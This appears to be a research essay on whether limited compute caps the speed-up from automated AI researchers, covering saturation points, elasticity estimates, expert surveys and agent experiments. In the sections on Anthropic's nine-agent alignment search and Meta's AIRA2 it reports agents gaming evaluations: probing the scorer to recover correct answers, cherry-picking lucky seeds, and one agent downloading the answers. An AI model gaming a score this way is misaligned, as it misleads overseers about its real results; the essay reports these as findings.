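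The three companies' shares also slightly favor the fixed-fraction hypothesis. If useful runs had a fixed size, a company with larger final runs could spend a smaller share of its budget on experiments. But OpenAI, which spent about 35 times as much on research and development compute as MiniMax, had the largest share of the three. However, a company at the frontier also has more to find out for itself, while followers can copy what works, and three companies are too few to separate these explanations.

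### Did progress slow as training runs grew?

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that near-frontier experiments cannot be essential to algorithmic progress. He points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen significantly over ten years. If these experiments limited progress, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it has.

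The size of the fall is uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If that rate and the four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute had both held for the past decade, the world could now run between a seventh and a sixtieth as many experiments at any given fraction of frontier size as it could ten years ago. The chip estimate is recent, however, and may not describe the whole decade.

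The usual reply is that we should look at individual companies' budgets instead of the world's total, because experiments take place inside companies, and the leading companies' budgets have grown much faster than the total. Suppose a company used to spend $1 million on each final run and $500,000 on experiments at 0.1% of that size. It could run 500 experiments at $1,000 each. If it now spends $100 million on a final run and $50 million on experiments, each experiment costs $100,000 and it can still run 500. On this account, progress held steady because the leading companies kept paying for the same number of experiments as the experiments grew larger, which is what the fixed-fraction hypothesis would require.

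Budgets have grown fast enough to make this plausible. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. If a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much compute each year as it did the year before, the company's compute grows nearly fourfold, close to the long-run growth rate of training runs. But the $50 billion includes compute for serving customers. The largest runs also probably took up a much smaller part of a company's compute in 2015 than they do now. If so, the number of near-frontier experiments fell inside companies as well, and Davidson's argument still partly holds.

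His other premise, that progress has not slowed, is also uncertain. Measures of algorithmic progress usually record how much less compute a new model needs to match an old one. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, most of that gain came from two changes whose value rises with scale. One of them, the Transformer, then saves more compute as training runs grow, even if researchers discover nothing new. So measured progress could have stayed steady while researchers produced fewer new ideas. Research staff at the leading companies also grew quickly over the period, which may have made up for a shortage of experiments.

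Davidson also argues that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. When a better algorithm halves the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, a group can run twice as many experiments at that level. Whitfill and Wu reply that this does not help if useful experiments are a fixed fraction of frontier size. The company will use the better algorithm in its next frontier run too, so an experiment at 0.1% of that run takes as much compute as before. They assume that the company uses the whole improvement to make a more capable model. If it kept aiming for the same level of ability for a while, both the frontier run and the experiments would need less compute, and the company could run more experiments with the same research budget.

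### How much compute successful ideas needed

A more direct approach is to look up how much compute researchers used to develop ideas that large models later adopted. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) does this for 36 innovations used in training the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, adding up the compute for all the experiments in each innovation's original paper.

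Nine of the 36 needed almost no training compute, because they are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic and researchers only had to check that the results matched. For the others, the compute used grew 2.53-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.86 to 3.38. That is faster than compute became cheaper, but slower than the four- to fivefold growth in training runs. Taking 4.5 as the growth of training runs, κ would be

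ln 2.53 ÷ ln 4.5 ≈ 0.6

with a range of about 0.4 to 0.8 from the confidence interval alone. A tenfold larger frontier would then go with about four times as much compute per innovation, which is between the two hypotheses.

This figure measures what researchers used, which may be more than they needed. People with more chips tend to run larger experiments, and Barnett notes that they could probably have managed with less. The figure also covers all the runs in a paper, so it could grow because researchers ran more experiments rather than larger ones. Other gaps in the data may make the estimate of κ too low. The papers leave out failed attempts, and few include the later, larger runs that persuaded a company to adopt the idea. If those confirming runs grew in step with the frontier, the true κ would be higher.

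The absolute amounts are still small. All the experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a millionth of the compute in a frontier run today. About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Small runs have therefore been enough to find many good ideas. But Barnett's list contains only successes, so we can't tell from it whether small runs are enough to distinguish those ideas from the many others that looked just as good at the time and failed at scale.

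A few of the innovations show that an experiment can be small in total computation but need a lot of hardware. Testing ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's training across many chips, took a negligible number of operations, but its developers ran it on hardware with about 600 times the capacity of the machine used for the original Transformer. Such experiments have to use more chips as frontier models grow, because problems with coordinating chips appear only when there are many of them. They need the chips only briefly, though, so they use little of an experiment budget.

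### Data that would separate the hypotheses

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, find it unclear whether experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier runs grow, and conclude that more data is needed to settle the matter. The limited data suggest to them that, if experiments do need proportionally more, AI systems that do AI research could not compress years of progress into months without more chips.

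Researchers could easily get some of that data from DataDecide, which includes models of 14 sizes, by treating several of those sizes in turn as the target. For the billion-parameter target, models of 150 million parameters reached a decision accuracy of about 80% with 1.9% of the target's compute. If accuracy depends on the fraction of the target's compute, models of about 20 million parameters should do equally well for a target of 150 million, since they too would use 1.9% of its compute. If it depends on absolute size, they should do no better for that target than they do for the billion-parameter one. Seed noise would blur the comparison, and a pattern among such small models might not continue to the frontier, but even a rough value of κ would be more direct evidence than anything in the companies' accounts.

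Running the same test near the frontier requires large runs of ideas that did badly in small ones, which only the companies can afford. Their records may already contain part of the answer. For each generation of models, a company could look up which small runs correctly predicted the effect of a change, and how large they were compared with the final run. If the share of the final run's size needed for a good prediction fell steadily from one generation to the next, the fixed-fraction hypothesis would be wrong.

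Spending records would help with the historical argument. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks companies to publish what they spend on experiments over time and in each area of research. These figures would replace the constant one-third and show whether companies came to run more or fewer near-frontier experiments. They would have to separate experiments from the compute that runs AI agents, because a growing research budget no longer guarantees more experiments. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

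The paper also proposes giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. As a cheaper substitute, companies could ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Either method would measure the elasticity of substitution without relying on wages and chip prices. To learn about κ, a company would have to repeat the experiment or survey as its frontier models grew and see whether the same amount of compute produced less progress each time.

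## How many automated researchers can share fixed compute before more add almost nothing?

A company that can copy an automated researcher at will still has to decide how many copies to run. The saturation point is the number of researchers beyond which adding another, with compute fixed, provides almost no information. It depends on how experimental results turn into progress. If the group adopts every good idea, progress stops rising once efficient runs use all the compute. If it keeps only the best idea, each additional researcher helps less than the last, and progress falls once the runs become too small to predict well. If labour and compute are complements, meaning each is of limited use without the other, progress approaches a ceiling as researchers are added.

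### If the group adopts every good idea

Let B be the experiment budget for a month, and k the number of runs that one researcher can plan, launch and interpret in that time. In the A/B testing problem, a group with plenty of similar ideas does best to fill its budget with runs of the efficient size, x*. The number of researchers this takes is

saturation point = B / (k × x*)

Any additional researchers can either leave the runs to others, which doesn't change the total value, or split the same compute into smaller runs, which lowers the total value.

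The last researchers before this point also add very little, because a smaller team can use all the compute by making each run larger. Suppose that each researcher in the example with 1,000 shops can manage one test. The first ten researchers bring the total gain to 2.58, and the next ten add 0.81. The next six, who bring the firm to its saturation point, add at most 0.1. Each new test takes shops from the existing tests, and at the efficient size this reduces their value by as much as the new test adds. The firm would lose about 3% of the possible gain if it stopped at 20 researchers, and nearly a quarter if it let 55 researchers each run a test.

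### If only the best idea counts

A group that can adopt only one idea has an expected gain proportional to r × E(n), where r is predictive validity and E(n) grows roughly like √(2 ln n). If compute were unlimited, r would stay the same however many ideas the group tested. With each researcher testing ten ideas, the gain in units of s × r would be 2.51 for ten researchers, 3.24 for a hundred and 3.85 for a thousand. Going from 100 researchers to 200 would add about 6%, and doubling the gain of the first ten would take more than 200,000 researchers. The gain would never stop growing, so the point where more researchers add almost nothing depends on how small an improvement the group counts as almost nothing.

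With compute fixed, the gain peaks and then falls as researchers are added, because more runs must each be smaller, and r falls as runs shrink. In the earlier example that divided up one frontier run, the best plan was 100 runs, which ten researchers could manage at ten runs each. If a hundred researchers made 1,000 smaller runs instead, the gain would fall from 1.76 to 1.30.

These figures assume that the true effects of ideas follow a normal distribution. If the effects have fat tails with index α, the effect of the best of n accurately tested ideas grows in proportion to n^(1/α). With an α of 3, doubling the number of ideas raises the best effect by 26%, even if the group has already tested thousands. A field with a few transformative ideas can therefore use many more researchers than one where ideas differ only modestly, if its tests stay accurate.

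### If labour and compute are complements

Economists often avoid counting runs and use a formula with a constant elasticity of substitution. Tom Davidson applies it to AI research in his note for Forethought:

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of progress, K is the compute for experiments and L is research labour, all set to 1 today. The weight α sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ), so a negative ρ means an elasticity below 1. In that case L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and with compute fixed the pace can never exceed

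ceiling = α^(1/ρ)

With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5⁻⁵, or 32 times today's pace. The table gives the pace for several amounts of labour, with equal weights and fixed compute.

| Labour compared with today | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 18 | 32 |
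| 1 million times | 5.6 | 24 | 109 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 | no ceiling |

Progress can approach the ceiling very slowly as labour grows. If ρ is −0.2, reaching half the ceiling takes nearly 14,000 times today's labour. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 times today's labour would still speed up progress by 14%, compared with 4% if ρ is −0.4.

Nobody knows the right value of ρ for AI research. Epoch AI took −0.4 from a study of American manufacturing, and Davidson was told that economists' estimates range from −1.2 to −0.15. For AI companies, Whitfill and Wu obtained one estimate that implies labour and compute are substitutes and another that implies they are strong complements.

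The ceiling depends heavily on both α and ρ, though Davidson treats α as less important and sets it at 0.5. With ρ at −0.2, the ceiling is about 410 if α is 0.3 and 6 if α is 0.7. At today's inputs, the weight α is roughly the percentage by which progress would speed up if compute grew by 1%, so a company could estimate it from small changes in its own compute, whereas ρ matters most for amounts of labour that no company has ever had.

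### When researchers use the same chips as their experiments

Operating automated researchers also takes compute. In this invented example, a company has 10²⁶ operations a month, and the smallest useful run takes 10²² operations. Each researcher can handle ten runs a month and takes 2 × 10²² operations to operate.

One researcher and its ten runs together need 1.2 × 10²³ operations, so about 833 researchers use the whole budget and make about 8,333 runs. In general,

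saturation point = B / (k × x + c)

where x is the size of a useful run and c is the compute needed to operate one researcher.

| Researchers | Share of compute that operates them | Runs they could handle | Runs the remaining compute allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 1,000 | 9,800 |
| 500 | 10% | 5,000 | 9,000 |
| 833 | 17% | 8,330 | 8,334 |
| 2,000 | 40% | 20,000 | 6,000 |
| 4,000 | 80% | 40,000 | 2,000 |
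| 5,000 | 100% | 50,000 | 0 |

Past 833 researchers, each additional one takes up the compute for two runs. The company could still gain by using 2,000 researchers, which leaves compute for 6,000 runs, if the extra thought made each run worth at least 39% more than it was with 833. At 5,000, the researchers use all the compute and cannot test anything.

If the researchers' own compute comes from a separate budget, a thousand of them use up the experiment budget with 10,000 runs. Adding more researchers then adds no runs, but the total stays level instead of falling. Budgets are rarely this separate in practice, because a company can usually move chips from one use to the other. Comparisons of agent teams can leave out the compute the agents themselves use. *AutoScientists* (2026), for instance, gives the systems it compares equal compute for experiments but not for the agents' reasoning,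 and acknowledges that its team of agents uses more tokens than the single agent it competes with.

Fewer researchers are needed to use the whole compute budget when each one works faster, so a count of researchers means little without their speed. If each one worked ten times as fast and used ten times as much compute, 83 would be enough.

If the company can adopt only one idea, it may do better with far fewer than 833 researchers. A team of 83 at the original speed could make only 830 runs, but each could be about twelve times larger. Testing more ideas gives the bigger team a 19% advantage, so the smaller team would do better if its larger runs raised predictive validity by more than 19%. In the earlier table of invented values, each tenfold increase in run size raised predictive validity by 29% to 167%.

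### More copies or better judgement

Adding copies of a researcher doesn't change how small a run can be and still be informative. A thousand copies that propose the same kinds of ideas and tune their runs in the same way will also make the same transfer errors. *AReaL-RSI* (2026), which develops a system for coordinating researcher agents, warns that parallel agents can waste compute by duplicating one another's work. But if the agents share everything, they may all settle on the same approach too early.

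Better judgement can make smaller runs useful. In the data experiments, lowering the learning rate made small runs much more predictive without more compute, and better rules for scaling hyperparameters removed part of Muon's apparent decline. If such improvements cut the smallest useful run in the worked example from 10²² operations to 10²¹, the saturation point would rise from 833 researchers to 3,333, and they could make 33,333 runs. That is only four times as many runs, though each would be a tenth the size, because operating the researchers would now take two thirds of the compute.

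Judgement also helps before a run starts. Suppose the researchers in the shop example think of ten ideas for every one they test, and their forecasts of each idea's quality have a correlation of only 0.3 with its true quality. Testing the tenth with the highest forecasts raises the mean quality of tested ideas from −5 to about −2.4. If the selected ideas still roughly follow a normal distribution, the efficient test size falls from 38 shops to about 15, and the total gain from 1,000 shops rises from 3.5 to about 16. Even weak forecasts therefore increase the total gain more here than quadrupling the number of shops would.

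This gives additional copies something useful to do, but with diminishing returns. If they thought of a hundred ideas for every test instead of ten, the mean would rise from −2.4 to −1.0. If their forecasts were no better than chance, the mean would stay at −5 however many ideas they produced. Asking a thousand copies to forecast the same idea would not help much, since copies of one model probably share most of their mistakes.

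The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, makes a similar distinction. Automating coding lets a company implement experiments faster, while "research taste" is skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), further improvements in coding matter less and less as limited compute holds experiments back. The fastest scenarios depend on AI systems getting better at research taste, which raises the value of each experiment. The group stresses that many of the model's settings are intuitive guesses.

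### What five AI researchers expected

Experts disagree widely on this question. In March 2024, Forethought interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies, found through its own contacts. It asked them about a scenario in which fast AI copies of every employee increase research labour 900-fold. Forethought summarised their estimates as progress 2 to 20 times faster than usual.

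The table gives the individual answers behind the range. Overall pace is the normal time for a given amount of progress divided by the time that progress would take in the scenario. The last column covers only the experimental part of a project.

| Researcher | Overall pace | Effect of making experiments smaller wherever possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times | 5% faster |
| 2 | 3.3 times | more than the 1.5 to 2 times from removing all bugs |
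| 3 | 20 times | 10 times faster |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 times | "massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | 3 to 10 times | 15% to 20% faster |

The figure of 20 comes from one researcher, who thought 60 years of progress might take three. That researcher also gave the highest numerical estimate for smaller experiments, and the researcher with the lowest overall estimate expected the least from smaller experiments. The fifth researcher doesn't fit this pattern, and five people are too few to establish one, but a large part of the disagreement seems to have been about how small useful runs can be.

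They also disagreed about how much the choice of experiments could improve. One thought that competent researchers already choose nearly as well as noisy results allow. Another suspected that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, and that researchers who chose better could find more of them. A third pointed out that AI systems could read the entire research literature, which no person can do.

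Estimates of the gain from better allocation of people and chips ranged from almost nothing to a hundredfold. One interviewee argued that chips were already in nearly constant use. Another expected large gains from removing the poor communication and conflicting incentives of human companies. But one interviewee warned that adding workers can also create work, such as reviewing each other's code.

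The fourth researcher expected a tenfold speedup over the first three years' worth of progress but only about threefold over ten years' worth. That pattern would make sense if abundant labour quickly used up the improvements that need little compute. The first and fifth researchers expected larger speedups over longer periods. One interviewee thought a new paradigm comparable to the Transformer was likely within three to ten years, and that abundant labour would speed up the exploratory work it required.

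The interviews do little to narrow down ρ. With equal weights and 900 times as much labour, a twofold speedup implies a ρ of about −1, and a twentyfold speedup about −0.07. That range covers nearly all the economic estimates Davidson cites. The interviewees had never worked with agents that could run experiments, and Forethought thinks their views best represent researchers who expect relatively fast progress.

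### The slow corporation

Another way to estimate the effect of abundant labour is to imagine taking labour away. One thought experiment compares three companies that each have 10 million chip-years of total compute on Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI.

| | Slow corporation | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Research staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
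| Quality of staff | median of today's leading companies | similar to today's leading companies | equal to the 100 best in the world |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

The automated company's 50 years represent one calendar year of work by AI researchers who think 50 times as fast as people. The slow corporation's staff would struggle to use 500 million chips well in one week, so the normal company should need at most a tenth of its year to match them. The increase in labour from the normal company to the automated one is at least as large as the increase from the slow corporation to the normal one, so it should also speed up progress at least tenfold, and perhaps twentyfold.

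This inference assumes that today's companies are not at a special point where labour is about to stop mattering. People who thought 50 times more slowly than we do could also argue that their level of labour was enough, and they would be wrong. Since nobody knows where the limits are, the argument treats the two steps as roughly symmetrical.

The symmetry is doubtful because companies choose how to divide their money between staff and chips. A company that chooses well will hire until another researcher adds about as much as the same money spent on chips. If progress has a bend like the one at the saturation point, today's companies are likely to be near it. This objection is not decisive, because companies cannot buy every kind of labour. They cannot hire people who think 50 times as fast, and they can hire only so many of the best, so they may still be well short of the bend for speed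 and quality.

Under the constant-elasticity formula, a tenfold slowdown from cutting labour need not imply a tenfold speedup from adding it. Suppose the slow corporation's shorter time and smaller staff amount to 250 times less labour, and that this makes progress exactly ten times slower. If ρ is −0.2, compute's weight must then be about 0.71, which limits progress to 5.5 times today's pace however much labour is added. Having 50 times the speed and 50 times the staff would make progress 3.7 times faster.

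The setup also exaggerates the slow corporation's difficulties. More chips cannot always make a training run finish in a week, so the corporation is short of time for its runs as well as for its staff's work. The argument's defenders ask the reader to ignore this effect, which is hard when the argument relies on intuition. The problem goes away if the corporation has 50 years with 200,000 chips and its staff work for four hours once a year. It could then leave long runs going between working sessions and would probably achieve much more.

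A company that had always had few staff and many chips would also have developed different methods, with more automatic tuning and faster training runs. The thought experiment compares an unprepared slow corporation with an automated company that knows how to use its staff. If the slow corporation had time to adapt, the gap between it and the normal company would shrink, and so would the predicted speedup.

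Compute for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025. Those who expect research to adapt take this as some evidence that it doesn't need a narrow balance between labour and compute. Whether they are right depends on whether the smallest useful run grows as frontier models get larger.

A thousand groups working in parallel might also duplicate each other's insights. If having 50 times as many workers helps only as much as making each worker 50^0.4 times as fast, it is equivalent to less than a fivefold speedup. But that penalty applies only to the number of workers, and the automated company's staff also think 50 times as fast.

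### Davidson's case for a weak bottleneck

Davidson thinks ρ for AI research probably lies between −0.2 and 0, which is higher than most estimates from the rest of the economy. He discounts those estimates partly because they come from situations where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two. Using them to predict the effect of a thousandfold increase applies the formula far outside the range where anyone has tested it, which is as good a reason to distrust a ceiling of 32 as a ceiling of 6.

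He also points out that estimates over longer periods tend to give a ρ closer to zero. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that companies at first cannot use a sudden abundance of labour well, but later invent methods that suit it. Davidson argues that AI researchers thinking at high speed might make this adjustment in days or weeks instead of decades. They could design the new methods that quickly, but they would still need experiments to test them.

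Economic data mostly show the effect of adding workers, but automated researchers could also be smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers what would happen if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was that progress would be six times faster. This is stronger evidence for treating better judgement separately from extra copies than for any particular ρ, since better choices make each experiment more valuable whatever the formula.

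Davidson finds a maximum speedup below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He lists what unlimited labour could do: find better ideas, design better experiments, stop failing runs early, optimise every part of the system and run smaller experiments. Manufacturing has no close equivalent to several of these. The list shows that the gains would be large, but not that they would exceed tenfold, and the value of smaller experiments is the point in dispute.

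He adds that AI research may need only one successful route, so if large experiments become a bottleneck, researchers can turn to better training data or to software that helps a finished model do more. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project likewise expects companies with vast amounts of labour to move towards research that needs less compute. However, some routes may produce less progress than others. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that compute is a bottleneck for innovations that help more at larger scale.

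Davidson concludes that compute probably won't prevent an early acceleration but could well slow it later. The table of paces partly supports him. With ten times today's labour, the pace is nearly the same whether ρ is −0.2 or zero, but with a thousand times as much, the pace at −0.2 is only a third of the pace at zero. In 2025 he estimated a 10% to 40% chance of a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were additional chips.

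### What happens when compute falls

The effect of a thousandfold increase in labour is hard to test, but a company could easily reduce some teams' compute. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimates that a fivefold cut in compute would slow algorithmic progress by a factor of about 2 with human researchers and about 3.5 with automated ones.

His estimate for human researchers assumes that progress is roughly proportional to the square root of compute, so a fivefold cut in compute slows them by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. Automated researchers slow down more because the cut also reduces how many of them can run. He assumes that a fivefold fall in their number reduces effective labour only √5-fold, because parallel workers are less useful than faster ones. The square root of that is about 1.5, so the total slowdown is 2.2 × 1.5, or 3.3. He rounds this up to 3.5, partly because he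 expects compute for experiments to matter more once research is automated.

The assumptions about saturation lead to very different predictions for the same cut. Suppose a group at its saturation point starts with 8,333 runs, and the number of researchers and the size of each run stay the same.

| Assumption | Progress left after a fivefold cut in compute |
|---|---|
| The group adopts every good idea | 20% |
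| Constant elasticity, equal weights, ρ = −0.2 | 42% |
| Progress proportional to the square root of compute | 45% |
| The group keeps only the best idea | 89% |

A company could tell the first and last of these apart by giving some teams a fifth of their usual compute for a few months. The middle two would be hard to distinguish this way because they give similar results for a cut in compute. They give very different results for a large increase in labour, since only one of them has a ceiling.

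The best evidence from a working company comes from Anthropic, but its compute was not fixed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated progress at about twice its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the assessment found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns so far. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot examine the basis for these conclusions.

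Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute. He uses a newer model by Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling both inputs would double the rate of progress, but doubling labour alone would multiply it by only 1.46. After accounting for the additional compute, Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below half. If he is right, the absence of a visible bottleneck at Anthropic is only weak evidence of how many researchers can share a fixed amount of compute.

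### What another researcher can add without new runs

An automated researcher added past the saturation point can still make the existing runs more useful. It can check code for mistakes before a run starts. Forethought's interviewees thought that removing every bug would speed up experiments by anything from 5% to fivefold. It can also reanalyse old results, predict which planned runs would not change a decision, and stop runs once their results are clear. Or it can work on better prompts and tools for finished models, or on improvements that need almost no training compute, as nine of the 36 innovations in Barnett's study did. In the worked example, operating the researcher takes as much compute as two runs a month. If it made the training code 1% more efficient, that would free enough compute for about 83 more runs a month, or for operating about 40 such researchers.

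## What have teams of AI agents running many small experiments shown?

A company could find a saturation point by fixing the compute for experiments, varying the number of agents that share it, and measuring how much they learn. It could find the best run size by keeping the agents the same and varying the size of their runs. Several groups have published searches by AI agents that come close to one of these tests. The most useful searches also included a test of the agents' discoveries on a larger model.

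### Nine agents on one alignment problem

At Anthropic, Wen and colleagues (not the group that compared optimisers) gave nine agents a problem from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. The problem is a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves, which they may one day have to do. A weak model with 500 million parameters labels training examples, for instance by marking which of two chatbot answers is better, and a stronger model with 4 billion parameters learns from these unreliable labels. The strong model scores 0 if it ends up no better than the weak one, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

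The agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each proposed ideas and ran experiments in its own computing environment, then shared findings and code with the others. Each training run took less than two hours. Within five days and 800 agent-hours, the team reached a score of 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000 in compute and model use. Two of the human researchers had earlier spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best score was 0.23.

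The 0.97 is probably too high. The agents could send predictions to the scoring service as often as they liked, so they were also using the test data to guide their search. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, kept the luckiest one and used it to train the next generation. Agents also worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. But the best method worked on two new kinds of data, maths and programming, so the gain was not just an artefact of the test. Another method worked on maths but failed on programming.

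Wen and colleagues then tried one of the better methods, which had scored 0.78 on the small models, on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with Anthropic's production training system. The best version improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The method relies on the strong model's initial preferences between answers, and Sonnet's were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect they asked for those preferences in the wrong way. The model, the data and the training system all changed at once, so nobody can tell how much of the drop in performance came from scale.

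The search may also have missed good ideas. Methods based on reinforcement learning mostly failed on the small models, but Wen and colleagues think they might work on more capable ones.

One study compared two teams of nine agents. Agents that each started with a different assigned research direction improved faster and finished with a higher score than agents that chose their own. Most of the agents without assigned directions soon settled on the same few approaches. Since the teams were the same size, the gain came from dividing up the work better.

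Preliminary tests also suggested that agents do better without a fixed workflow. When they had none, they checked an idea's main assumption with a quick, small experiment and did a full training run only if the assumption held. A fixed workflow made them start full runs too early.

### Hundreds of five-minute runs

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, released a tool called autoresearch. A single agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the change if the loss on held-out text falls, and repeats. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that one search ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, a success rate of 3%. The website Garry's List reports a higher rate, with 29 of 276 changes kept, for a search on eight H100 chips. The two counts may come from different stages of the same search.

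Karpathy's own account is in nanochat's *Leaderboard*, which records how long eight H100s take to train a model that matches GPT-2 on 22 tests. The agent had worked on 12-layer models, which take about five minutes to train on that hardware. When Karpathy applied its changes to a 24-layer model, the time needed to match GPT-2 fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Each 24-layer run took more than 20 times as long as one of the agent's 12-layer runs.

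He was right to repeat the larger run five times, because the tests are noisy. Seven identical runs of the previous recipe had scored between 0.251 and 0.268, and three fell short of GPT-2's 0.257. The new recipe averaged 0.269 and the old one 0.257, a difference of about four standard errors. The new models also reached a slightly lower loss with 8% less training text.

The small runs were therefore a good guide to the combined effect of the changes at the larger size. The retest covered all the changes together, so a few may have produced most of the gain while others had no effect or made results worse. In a similar contest, Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents reduce the number of steps needed to train a 124-million-parameter model to a given loss, starting from 3,250. The search kept some components that slowed training. When Prime Intellect had components removed one at a time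 from Claude's best recipe, and let Claude retune some settings, the record fell by about 20 more steps.

Retesting each of the 20 changes separately at the larger size would have been affordable. Karpathy (2025), in *nanochat*, puts the price of an eight-chip machine at about $24 an hour, so two days of searching costs about $1,150 and one 24-layer run less than $50. All 20 retests would have cost under $1,000. For the same amount again, Karpathy could have tested 20 of the changes the agent rejected, to see whether small runs were discarding changes that help larger models.

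The search used a single model size, so we can't tell from it whether another size would have found more improvements. It does illustrate the advantage of small runs when their results transfer. In the same two days, the agent could have done only about 27 runs of the 24-layer model. If 3% of changes had also succeeded at that size, it would have found about one improvement instead of 20.

The leaderboard also includes a setting that did not transfer from a smaller model to a larger one. The original batch size of half a million tokens suited 12-layer models, but Karpathy found that a million worked better for a 26-layer model. The larger batch cut training time from 2.91 hours to 2.76.

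The largest recent gain on the leaderboard came from a human contributor who found a better training dataset. The time fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02, a percentage improvement more than twice the agent's. In a second round of autoresearch, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in another project that trains small models quickly. The time fell again, to 1.65 hours, partly because of changes to the architecture. Both cases suggest that the source of ideas matters as well as the number of runs.

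All of these experiments were far smaller than frontier training runs. Training a model to match GPT-2 takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, and a frontier run takes more than two million times as many. Karpathy expects the leading companies to use many agents to tune small models, then try the best ideas on larger and larger ones.

### When agents choose by unreliable scores

Agents that pick the best of many experiments are also exposed to the winner's curse. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) measured the damage in *AIRA2*. They built a team of research agents at Meta and tested it on 30 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. The main measure is percentile rank, roughly the percentage of competitors the agents would have beaten.

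The standard team has eight agents, each with its own Nvidia H200 chip, and works for 72 hours, so a search uses 576 chip-hours. A single program can run for up to nine hours. When an agent finishes, it receives a good solution from a shared pool to improve, or two to combine.

Earlier systems of this kind got worse when they searched for longer. Researchers blamed overfitting, in which an agent keeps choosing whatever does best on its validation data until the solution suits that data and little else. Hambardzumyan and colleagues got a similar result when they let agents choose their own validation data and report their own scores, with an average percentile rank of 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. They then used the same validation data for every solution, hid the answers from the agents, and did the scoring outside the agents' control. The average rank rose to 71.8 after 24 hours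 and 76.0 after 72.

To test whether the agents had been overfitting, the researchers compared choosing the final solution with the data that had guided the search and choosing it with data held out from the search. The choice made little difference, so most of the earlier decline came from noise, including lucky data splits and faulty scoring code. In one case, a bug gave perfect scores regardless of the data and ruined the rest of the search.

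After 72 hours, reliable scoring was worth about 20 percentile points. Going from one agent and chip to eight was worth 12.5.

Reliable scoring did not stop the agents from taking shortcuts. On another set of 20 research tasks, the agents beat the best recorded result on 11, but an audit of the code found legitimate methods in only six of those. In one of the other five, an agent had downloaded the answers.

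A competition to predict magnetic interactions between atoms also shows how a short run can mislead. An agent gave its model a second quantity to learn, and the score fell. It would probably have dropped the idea if it had looked only at the score, but it checked the logs and saw that training had used only 15 minutes of the nine hours allowed and that the loss was still falling. It then trained a larger model for longer and won a medal, which no other reported agent had done on that task.

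### More workers with the same chip-hours

Hambardzumyan and colleagues also varied the size of the team. The table shows the average percentile rank.

| Agents, each with its own chip | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

From 24 hours onwards, eight agents did no better than four, even though they had twice the compute. The gains seem to have levelled off, but each extra agent came with its own chip, so the table doesn't show whether extra labour or extra compute had stopped helping.

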